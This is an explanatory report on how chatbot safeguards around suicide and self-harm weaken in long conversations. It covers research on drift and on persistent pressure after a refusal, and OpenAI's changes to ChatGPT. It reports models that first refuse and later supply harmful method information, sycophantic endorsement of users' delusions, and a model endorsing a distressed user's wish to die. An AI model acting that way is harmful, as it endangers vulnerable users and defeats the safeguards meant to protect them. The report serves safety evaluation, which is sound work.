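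Single-question tests leave out the rest of the conversation. This is their largest omission, because people rarely ask one well-formed question and leave after the answer. In 2025, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University found that models which first refused to give method information later supplied it. Stamatis and colleagues repeated that test with newer models, which gave safe replies in nearly every run. However, the test covers only two scenarios, and success in them may not carry over to others.

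A chatbot that responds to suicidal thoughts by recommending a helpline would do well on most single-question tests, but many people will say no, and these tests don't measure what the chatbot does next. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) has a simulated user turn down outside help up to ten times. The study records how long the chatbot keeps recommending outside help, whether it asks what is stopping the person, and whether it begins to present itself as their source of support.

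## Tests of long conversations: how safety changes with length

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous question may answer it later in the same conversation. This can happen in three ways, although people often describe it as safeguards wearing down. With accumulated chance, the risk in each reply stays the same, but a longer conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. With drift, the risk in each reply grows as the conversation continues, even though the user isn't trying to change how the chatbot answers. With deliberate persistence, the user keeps pressing for something the chatbot has refused.

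A tester could separate the effects of chance, drift and persistence. Asking one question in many fresh sessions measures chance. Asking it again after a long, ordinary conversation tests for drift. To measure persistence, the tester would compare a user who keeps pressing with one who does not, over conversations of the same length. None of the studies below makes all of these comparisons, so their results often have more than one possible explanation.

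### The arithmetic of many replies

Suppose that each reply is safe 99.5% of the time and that failures are independent, so one failure does not change the chance of another. The chance that 300 replies in a row are all safe is then 0.995^300, or about 22%. The chance of at least one failure is about 78%, and a conversation of that length contains 1.5 failures on average.

The chance of a failure falls to 26% if each reply is safe 99.9% of the time, and to 3% at 99.99%. To keep it below 1%, a company would need a failure rate of about one reply in 30,000.

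This calculation should include only replies to risky messages, because a chatbot helping with geometry has little opportunity to give method information. But some users send many risky messages. Figures from Adam Raine's lawyers imply about 51 chats a day with self-harm language in April 2025, a rate that would reach 300 in six days.

Tests of single questions can easily miss a failure rate this low. If a model fails 0.5% of the time and a researcher asks it a question 100 times, as the RAND team did, there is a 61% chance that every answer will be safe. A model can therefore get a perfect score in such a test and still have a high risk of failing during a long conversation, even if its failure rate doesn't rise as the conversation goes on.

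### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured what happens when a user persists after a refusal. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A second copy of each model played the user, with instructions to pursue one harmful goal throughout the conversation. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

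The researchers defined depth as the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. The chatbot has replied six times by depth 11 and 51 times by depth 101.

For the short conversations, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every step and followed every branch. This produced 2,048 paths from one opening request, and they repeated the process ten times for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so they could not follow every branch in the long conversations. Instead, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

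| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

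The risk in each reply rose as conversations got longer. The table gives the share of safe replies at a given point in the conversation rather than a running total, so the greater number of chances for an unsafe reply in a longer conversation can't explain these results.

In every row, roughly 70% of the total fall in safety had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest came over the next 45 replies. A safeguard that switches on only after an hour of conversation would have missed most of that fall.

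The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so many of the failures at depth 101 probably came from models that had begun complying much earlier. The 15% safe rate at that depth therefore does not mean that a model that had refused 50 times would comply on the next attempt.

During parts of the long conversations, the simulated user's messages became milder while the chatbot's replies continued to get worse. After a depth of 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the user's messages as safe, but a smaller share of the replies. If the chatbot had responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have produced safer replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the earlier conversation was affecting the answers, but they note that a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal. For example, a polite request to continue is harmful if the previous answer was harmful.

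These results are weak evidence of how often a person in a suicidal crisis would receive method information. Neither request concerned suicide, and the simulated user was designed to be hostile. The models were much smaller than those behind the main ChatGPT and Gemini apps. OpenAI has run long-conversation tests on its own models, which the next section covers. Two requests are too few to represent harmful requests in general, and medical advice is hard to grade because a classifier may reject an answer that a doctor would accept.

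Each first-reply figure for the short conversations comes from only 20 replies, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. Salmani and Lewis also acknowledge that a hostile conversation may influence the classifier and make later replies look worse than they are. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from 100% to 22%.

Someone in crisis, like someone attacking a chatbot, may ask again and again, as Adam did according to his family's lawyers. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of pressure in *The Slow Drift of Support* by simulating 50 patients who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 exchanges. In one version, the patient followed a fixed script that gradually became more serious. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the chatbot had started to give way.

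Chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the scripted conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. In the conversations that failed, the first breach came after an average of 9.2 exchanges with the script and 4.6 with the adaptive patient. The adaptive patient's pressure therefore made chatbots fail sooner but not noticeably more often, although the failure rate with the script was already too high to rise much.

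The scripted version does not measure drift alone, because the scripts started with everyday subjects and moved to difficult ones later. A chatbot had less opportunity to fail in the early exchanges, so the later breaches may reflect the script. Most of the breaches were also far less serious than giving out method information. About half were promises that everything would certainly be fine, and replies that condoned self-harm were uncommon.

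### Distressed users who are not attacking the chatbot

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases in which people suffered severe harm after using chatbots, with three cases for each of six problems, including suicide, depression and psychosis. A language model turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote the users' messages in advance so that each user's condition gradually worsened.

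The team ran every scenario with four models, producing 8,640 conversations that averaged about 18 exchanges. They then used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each reply improved the user's situation, worsened it or made no difference. The simulated users did not react to the replies or deliberately press for forbidden answers.

Three of the models did better as the conversations continued. The table shows the share of replies that improved the situation across all six problems combined.

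| Model | Early stage of crisis | Middle stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 54% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 44% | 46% |
| Euryale 70B | 26% | 26% | 26% |

This looks like the opposite of what Salmani and Lewis found, but the simulated users were also becoming more explicit about their distress, and models recognise a plain statement of danger more easily than a hint. Drift may have been present but smaller than the benefit of clearer messages. Length on its own does not make every kind of reply worse, and a chatbot can respond most poorly in the early, subtle part of a conversation.

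Euryale, an adapted Llama model that people widely use for companionship and role-play, did not improve. In the suicide scenarios, 59% of its replies made the situation worse, while 92% of GPT-5's improved it. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the stage of the conversation.

Some failures would have counted as safe in a test of refusals. The team found 810 harmful replies in a group made up largely of bare refusals, nearly all from Llama 4 Maverick. A model would score well under Salmani and Lewis's method for answering a harmful request this way, but the same reply would leave a person describing a crisis without support or any suggestion of where to find it.

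The judging method limits what we can conclude from these results about long conversations. GPT-5-mini judged replies using a description of the scenario, including its harmful outcome, but without the earlier messages. It could not detect that a reply had ignored something the user disclosed ten messages before, and the description of the outcome may have led it to rate ordinary small talk at the start more harshly.

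In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on messages written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. They scored how much of each clinician's checklist a reply satisfied, giving more weight to the most important items. The models scored 74.2% on conversations with a single user message and 68.5% on longer ones. Nearly all the longer conversations had just three user messages, so models may do worse even in a short exchange than on a single question. But the two groups contained different conversations, so the longer ones may have been more difficult for other reasons, and Rein and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

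They also published 20 much longer conversations, averaging about 40 exchanges, in which people deliberately tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophantic engagement. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they do not show when the model failed.

The best evidence of drift comes from real users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after using chatbots. The researchers gave other models parts of these conversations and asked each model to write the next reply. They did not add the new replies to the conversation or change the user's next message. They could therefore vary how much of the earlier conversation a model saw while keeping the user's latest message the same.

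When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with up to 20 messages of history. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when another 350 messages came before that history. The users were not trying one way after another to break a safeguard, and they made no new demands, so the most natural explanation is drift, or at least an effect of the earlier conversation.

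GPT-5.4 failed by doing too little to protect the user. It did not facilitate self-harm in any of its replies to the shorter histories, and Moore and colleagues found no clear effect of length on facilitating harm. The result is good evidence that a long history can make a chatbot less protective, but not that it makes this model more likely to give method information.

It also comes from only six of the 18 participants, who supplied the conversations used to measure whether a model discourages self-harm. Only users with very long conversations could supply the longest histories, and they may have differed from the other users in other ways. The language model that judged the replies was about 78% accurate, measured against human labels.

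An earlier study of the same collection of transcripts, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The original chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. All the participants had reported harm, so these percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

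Simulated users may eventually let researchers test long conversations on a larger scale without putting anyone in danger. *SimAI* (2026) describes long conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three models. The models failed in ways similar to those psychologists had found through role-play. Researchers still need to check whether results from simulated users predict what happens to real ones.

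### Possible causes

Salmani and Lewis point first to training. Developers teach models to refuse mostly with short examples, often one harmful request and one reply. A model may therefore learn to refuse at the start of a conversation but not after 50 messages. The high scores at the first reply fit this explanation. So do the results for GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm in 70% of Moore and colleagues' shorter tests, compared with 30% for the older GPT-4o, but still got worse with a longer history. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training one copy of a model on short conversations and another on long ones, then comparing them.

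Another possible cause is the model's own earlier concessions. Its previous replies are part of the text it continues, so agreeing once may make it more likely to agree again. This could explain why replies kept getting worse even when Salmani and Lewis's simulated user became milder.

Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of earlier bad replies from the effect of length. They estimated how a model's behaviour changed with each additional 100 messages, while allowing for how often its earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Efforts to discourage harm still fell by about four percentage points per 100 messages, so earlier bad replies do not seem to explain all of the decline. The calculation cannot rule out other differences between short and long histories, such as a user who has become more desperate.

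A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a user on a series of small points and end up agreeing with something dangerous. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated distressed users in pairs of 16-turn conversations. The two users in each pair had the same background and growing distress, but one also had a delusion, such as believing that suffering served a spiritual purpose. Models detected the distress about equally often in both, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the distress was part of a delusion.

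The failures followed the models' growing acceptance of the user's beliefs, not their sympathy for the user's feelings. This distinction also matters for suicidal users, though the effect may be weaker when a user is hopeless rather than delusional.

In the delusional version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the user's belief in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Language models can therefore largely avoid sycophancy in long conversations. Sycophancy may explain why some models fail often but not why they fail more as conversations get longer, because Moore and colleagues found no clear effect of length on sycophancy in general.

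Memory across sessions could carry any of these effects into later conversations, which might explain why ChatGPT replied badly from the start of Zane Shamblin's last one.

There is little experimental evidence on memory. Moore and colleagues did not include it in their tests, and when they ran GPT-4o again on the old conversations, it facilitated harm in 6.7% of its replies, compared with 11.7% in the original transcripts. They suggest that memory, hidden instructions or a different version of the model could explain the difference. But they had chosen these conversations because the original replies were harmful, so regression to the mean would probably make a second run less harmful even if the product had not changed.

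### Drift away from the assistant character

The explanations so far concern what a model writes, whereas *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for a change inside the model. A language model can imitate many kinds of speaker, and developers train it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. The paper examines whether a model can slip out of that character during a conversation.

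The researchers had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing text. They then averaged the activations separately for the ordinary assistant and for the other roles. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant state.

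Next, other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. In one conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama 3.3 70B and eventually hinted at wanting to die. By then, the model had moved well away from the assistant end, and it endorsed the idea.

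A model playing another character is more likely to give harmful answers, though it does not always do so. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B take on a role in its first reply and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

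Lu and colleagues also tested whether holding a model near its usual character would make it safer. They set a minimum position on the axis. Whenever the activations fell below it, the software added just enough of the assistant direction to bring them back up. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in a test where users tried to get around the safeguards by assigning the model a character. It did not lower the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. In the conversation with the distressed user, the adjusted Llama identified the danger and encouraged contact with other people.

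Changing the activations changed the answers, which supports a causal role for the assistant character. However, the evidence about suicide consists of two example conversations with simulated users, and the three models were not among the most capable available. Outsiders cannot apply the method to a model whose internal workings a company keeps private.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. When a model appears to wear down gradually, part of the reason may be that the conversation is becoming more emotional and the model is responding to each new message.

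The movement was also reversible. In one example, Qwen had taken on a criminal character and was answering unethical questions. After several practical requests, it returned to the assistant end and then refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts. By contrast, milder messages did not restore safety in Salmani and Lewis's conversations. However, the studies used different models, and a polite message that pursues the same harmful goal does not change the subject. It is still unclear how much of the risk disappears when the conversation moves on.

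### Why failures cluster

The 78% figure for 300 replies assumes that failures are independent. Real failures tend to cluster, because replies in one conversation share a user, a subject, stored memories and earlier mistakes.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with a language model writing the user's messages. When the first reply had violated one of the paper's requirements for good behaviour, the tested model violated the same requirement in 69.1% of cases at the second reply, 67.4% at the third and 67.5% at the fourth.

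The invented example below shows how much this can change. In both columns, each conversation has 300 replies and the average failure rate is 0.5% per reply. In the left column, every reply carries the same risk. In the right column, the chatbot never fails in 95% of conversations, but in the other 5% each reply has a 10% chance of failing.

| | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
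| Average failure rate per reply | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Conversations with at least one failure | 78% | 5% |
| Average number of failures in those conversations | about 2 | 30 |

When bad replies are clustered, they affect far fewer people but harm each of them much more. Someone may ignore one bad reply among hundreds of good ones, but may come to rely on bad replies after receiving 30. The 5% of users who receive many bad replies are also unlikely to be a random sample. The evidence from distressed and delusional users suggests that vulnerable people would be overrepresented, so an average over all users would be least accurate for those in the most danger.

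Clustering also makes testing harder. If failures were independent, a researcher who read 33 of these conversations, with 9,900 replies in total, would expect to find about 50 failures. If failures cluster as in the example, there is an 18% chance that all 33 conversations come from the safe group and the researcher finds none. The number of separate conversations therefore matters more than the number of replies, and reporting only the number of replies can make a small test look large.

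Clustering helps monitoring in one way, because one failure helps predict others. In the clustered example, after one failure, the next reply in the conversation is 20 times as likely to fail as an average reply, whereas it would be no more likely to fail if failures were independent. A company that detects one failure can review the earlier messages and change how the chatbot handles the rest of the conversation before most of the other failures happen.

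## Reading the whole conversation: OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. The company gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. A spokesperson repeated the admission the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

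OpenAI also wrote that its classifiers, which are meant to block replies that break the rules, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. It was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Changing a classifier's threshold can correct some of its mistakes, but it won't help ChatGPT respond to a disclosure from an earlier chat if the software never passes that disclosure to the model.

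### Safe completion, routing and breaks

GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model earlier that month. OpenAI trained it with a new method, safe completion, in which the model learns to answer the safe part of a request and refuse the rest. For example, if a student asks why suicide rates differ between two countries and how lethal the common methods are in each, ChatGPT should explain the difference in rates and leave out how lethal the methods are.

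This is better than refusing everything, but OpenAI says a safe completion may be "a partial or high-level answer". With suicide, even a high-level answer can be dangerous. A general comparison of methods, for example, contains no instructions but is still method information.

By October, OpenAI's software had also begun looking for signs of sensitive conversations and routing those conversations to safer models, whichever model the user had chosen. This mattered because people could still choose GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but Gizmodo reports that the company promised to bring it back for paying users after people who felt attached to it objected.

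Routing a conversation to a safer model works only if the software detects the danger, and OpenAI's classifier allegedly gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%. The safer model also takes over a conversation that already contains another model's replies, including any harmful ones.

The third change was a reminder to take a break during very long sessions. It may help someone who has lost track of time, but OpenAI has not reported whether people take the breaks or are safer afterwards. A reminder based on length would also come too late to prevent failures early in a conversation. And if the user comes back to the same chat an hour later, the earlier messages are still there.

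### The October 2025 test results

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published the results on 27 October. It estimated that, in real use, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often after the update. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from GPT-4o.

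OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave separate scores for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, the category closest to method information. A language model checked each reply for content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5 and scores for several other models. Instant models reply quickly, while Thinking models reason for longer before answering. The table shows the percentage of replies without prohibited content.

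| Model | Intent, October report | Instructions, October report | Intent, November report | Instructions, November report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 87.4 | 80.5 | 89.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 93.3 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | – | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | – | – | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | – | 95.8 | 95.0 |

In the October report, the failure rate fell from 19.5% to 11.0% for self-harm instructions and from 12.6% to 6.7% for intent. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the 11.0% rate does not mean that ChatGPT gave out prohibited content in 11% of all conversations about self-harm instructions.

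A test like this can detect progress on known problems, but it can also make a new model look better than it is. The test includes mistakes that people found in the old model, but the new model may make different ones, which the test will not include until people find them.

The November report shows how much the results depend on the test. The October update's improvement on intent disappeared, with both versions scoring 89.3%, but the failure rate on instructions still fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. There is therefore stronger evidence that the update made ChatGPT better at withholding instructions than that it improved replies about intent.

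According to OpenAI, these tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they resemble cases where ChatGPT routes a conversation that has gone wrong to another model. GPT-5 Thinking did especially well, with a failure rate of 2.1% on instructions. But it scored only 46.6% on a test involving delusions, psychosis and mania, where the October version of Instant scored 94.4%. Some users are suicidal and also have delusions, and the safer model for one problem may not be the safer one for the other.

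GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 6.4% of self-harm tests that included an image, up from 2.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI said it was working on this. Image tests matter because some of the most serious warning signs in the Raine complaint were photographs.

OpenAI also created a set of long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, again choosing ones that were likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them, but did not explain whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If 5% of replies fail, independently of one another, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 5% if the figure refers to whole conversations.

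### What a wider view adds

Most of these tests measure how a model replies when evidence of risk appears somewhere in the current conversation, but such evidence can also come from outside it.

| Level | What the company can use | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One message | Anything the user said before |
| Conversation | All the messages in one session | Disclosures in other sessions |
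| Several sessions | Earlier conversations, or notes about them | Whether the user's situation has changed |
| Account | Age, amount and times of use, earlier flags | The reason for a change in use |
| Outside information | What relatives, friends or clinicians know | Often all of it, because nobody has told the company |

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to write a notice seeking a new home for their cat by Friday. The request is ordinary on its own, but earlier in the same conversation the user wrote that everyone would be better off without them. Ten days ago, in a different chat, they wrote that they planned to end their life on that same Friday. Their account also shows that they recently began using ChatGPT at four in the morning. With this context, the notice looks like preparation for death, and the best reply is probably to ask directly whether the user is still thinking about suicide.

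Information from outside the conversation could again change how the request should be interpreted. The user may be moving on Friday to a flat that does not allow pets, and may already have told a sister and a doctor about the suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would be right to ask either way, because a question does little harm if the worry is wrong. Safe completion alone would not produce that question, since no part of the request is unsafe.

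To put invented numbers on the same example, suppose that a million people ask for help finding a pet a new home, and 500 of them are preparing to die. Based on the request alone, the chance that a user is in danger is 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that 200 of the 500 named a date in an earlier chat. Another 200 of the remaining 999,500 people have something similar in their history, perhaps because they were writing fiction or because the crisis has passed. Half of the 400 people with such a history are in danger.

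One earlier disclosure raises the probability that a user is in danger from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2. That is a strong reason to ask the user a question but a weak basis for drastic action, because the company would be wrong about half of these users. It would also miss the 300 people in danger who never named a date.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI announced two changes to ChatGPT on 14 May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The company said it had trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, so that it can treat a later request differently. OpenAI also added safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, to carry information between conversations.

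A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and for now the work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a note, how much of the past it should cover, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

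In the example of the cat, a note might record that the user had planned to end their life on the coming Friday. It should not record the cat's name or the user's taste in music, which ChatGPT's ordinary memory might keep. With the note, ChatGPT is meant to de-escalate, refuse to give dangerous details or direct the user to help, even if the new conversation looks harmless.

Safety summaries address a real gap. A summary could have carried Zane Shamblin's disclosure of daily suicidal thoughts into his last conversation, but ChatGPT responded badly that night even to plain statements of danger.

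### What the improvement figures leave out

OpenAI tested these changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, measuring how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports a 50% improvement in long single conversations. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39%. The company did not publish the scores from before or after the changes.

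Without a baseline, readers can't tell much from these percentages about how often ChatGPT still fails. Each of the three rows below shows a 50% improvement in the share of safe responses.

| Safe before | Safe after | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 64% | 96% | 4% |

If OpenAI meant that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, that share was at most 67% before the update, since it cannot now exceed 100%. ChatGPT must then have failed at least a third of these single-conversation tests before the update and, by the same reasoning, at least 28% of the tests across several conversations. If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by 50%, the old failure rate could have been almost anything.

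The two tests probably measured different abilities, which would explain why the failure rate was a third in May when OpenAI had reported "over 95% reliability" in October. Users in the October test conversations asked for instructions, whereas in May an earlier part of the conversation changed the meaning of a later request. A model can be good at refusing open requests for method information but poor at noticing disguised ones.

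The safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. These averages could hide a minority of very bad summaries. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an accuracy average of 4.34 could mean that no summary scored below 4, or that as many as one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. For relevance, fewer than one in 50 could have scored 1. Accuracy is therefore the bigger concern. A relevant but false summary could be worse than none, because it would give ChatGPT a false account of what the user had said.

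### Private notes and mistaken inferences

A record of someone's suicidal thoughts is among the most sensitive information a company can hold. Some users may start a new chat to move on from a bad night, and others may confide less if they know that ChatGPT can use what they disclose in later chats. OpenAI says the notes are narrow, temporary and rarely used. These limits are sensible, but in its May announcement the company did not say how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read, correct or delete notes about themselves.

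Such a system can also be extended to other purposes. In May, OpenAI wrote that it might explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had improved how its cybersecurity safeguards handle context from several conversations. That may be justified, and it does not show that OpenAI reused anyone's notes about suicide. But users who accept the notes for suicide prevention have not necessarily accepted them for other purposes.

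An accurate note from last week can still mislead ChatGPT if the crisis it describes has ended. A note may also be about a character in a novelist's book, or the model may have mistaken a friend's danger for the user's own. If ChatGPT then treats ordinary questions as warning signs, the user may feel watched and stop talking.

OpenAI replies that the notes did not noticeably change the quality of everyday chats, and that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. These results are reassuring about ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet help. They do not show what happens to people whose notes are wrong, who are likely to be a very small share of any such test. OpenAI could test this by deliberately giving the model false or outdated notes and counting how often it becomes needlessly cautious.

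The harm from a mistake also depends on how the company uses the note. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer, and a mistaken refusal may withhold something useful. Mistakenly alerting another person could do far more damage, so an alert should require stronger evidence.

### GPT-6 and the problem of checking OpenAI's results

OpenAI has since made its tests more like the conversations in the lawsuits. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. The company tested the model on its own and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations, and reported significant gains on all these tests.

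In another test, a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply, but this one grades all of them, so a model cannot pass by giving a safe last reply after unsafe ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on self-harm than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used for comparison. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, did about as well as their predecessors.

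The result is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Because bad replies tend to cluster, the share of conversations with at least one serious failure would be a better measure of the danger to an individual.

In the system card, Astra improves most strikingly at resisting deliberate attempts to get around its refusals. In a fixed set of such attacks, it refused 97.3% of high-risk biology requests, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set covers biology, violence and cyberattacks but not suicide. Astra may also be better at refusing a suicidal user who keeps asking for method information, but OpenAI would have to test that separately.

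OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests while handling harmful ones more safely. This is evidence against the common worry that giving a model more context about its users will make it suspicious of everything. But the finding covers sensitive requests in general, so Astra could still be too cautious with people who once mentioned suicide.

All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own product. The company chooses the conversations, writes the policies and reports the scores, and outsiders cannot rerun the tests. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in long conversations. The Decoder describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors.

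OpenAI's main defence is that it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and made the tests deliberately hard. It has also published unfavourable results, such as the setback with images and the lack of improvement on intent. This is evidence of good faith, but it does not replace independent testing. Consulting experts does not make up for the missing baseline, and hard tests do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

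Measuring failures in ordinary use is difficult even for OpenAI. When it compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the previous model in trials with real users, it found no clear change in replies about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI cautioned that such measurements have wide margins of error, because bad replies are rare and the trials were relatively small. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and could run larger trials, but that would expose more people to a model it had not yet shown to be safe.

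In *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) tried to get harmful answers from six proprietary models across 16 psychiatric conditions. Safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm, and failure rates reached 100% for some other conditions, including major depression and eating disorders. This suggests that developers have made progress on suicide. But a person with severe depression may be in danger without mentioning suicide, and the safeguards may then protect them much less.

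Moore and colleagues' experiment on drift tests long conversations more directly. GPT-5.4, released after the October 2025 update, still became less protective when given a long conversation history, but it predates GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6. Repeating the experiment on the newer models, with and without safety summaries, would show whether OpenAI's changes help in conversations the company did not choose.

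### The October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI has made similar changes to its written rules. In October 2025 it revised the Model Spec to ask models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. It has also told its models to take extra care, when users are under 18, with suicide and self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The instruction about secrecy is relevant to the case of Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT allegedly advised on hiding an injury.

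A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section called "consider context carefully" explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. Minimising harm, one of the Model Spec's five core values, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

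In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This matters for suicide risk, where the difficult cases depend most on context. A model needs little guidance when a user has just announced a plan to die, but more when the relevant context is a ten-day-old note, a request about a cat and a plausible house move.

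The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new ways to train them.

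## Stopping or continuing the conversation: Claude, Gemini and clinical practice

When a chatbot detects that a user may be suicidal, it can either keep talking or stop and show a helpline number. Anthropic built Claude to keep talking. Google's Gemini leaned towards stopping until 2026, when Google made it more like Claude. The choice matters most for people who have told nobody else, like the woman in NPR's report who confided only in ChatGPT.

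### Claude and its banner

Anthropic described its approach in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* in December 2025. A classifier scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios about suicide. When it detects either, a banner offers ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find services in the user's country. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Claude keeps replying after the banner appears. Anthropic trains it to respond with compassion and direct users to human help, and the app's system prompt adds instructions for sensitive conversations.

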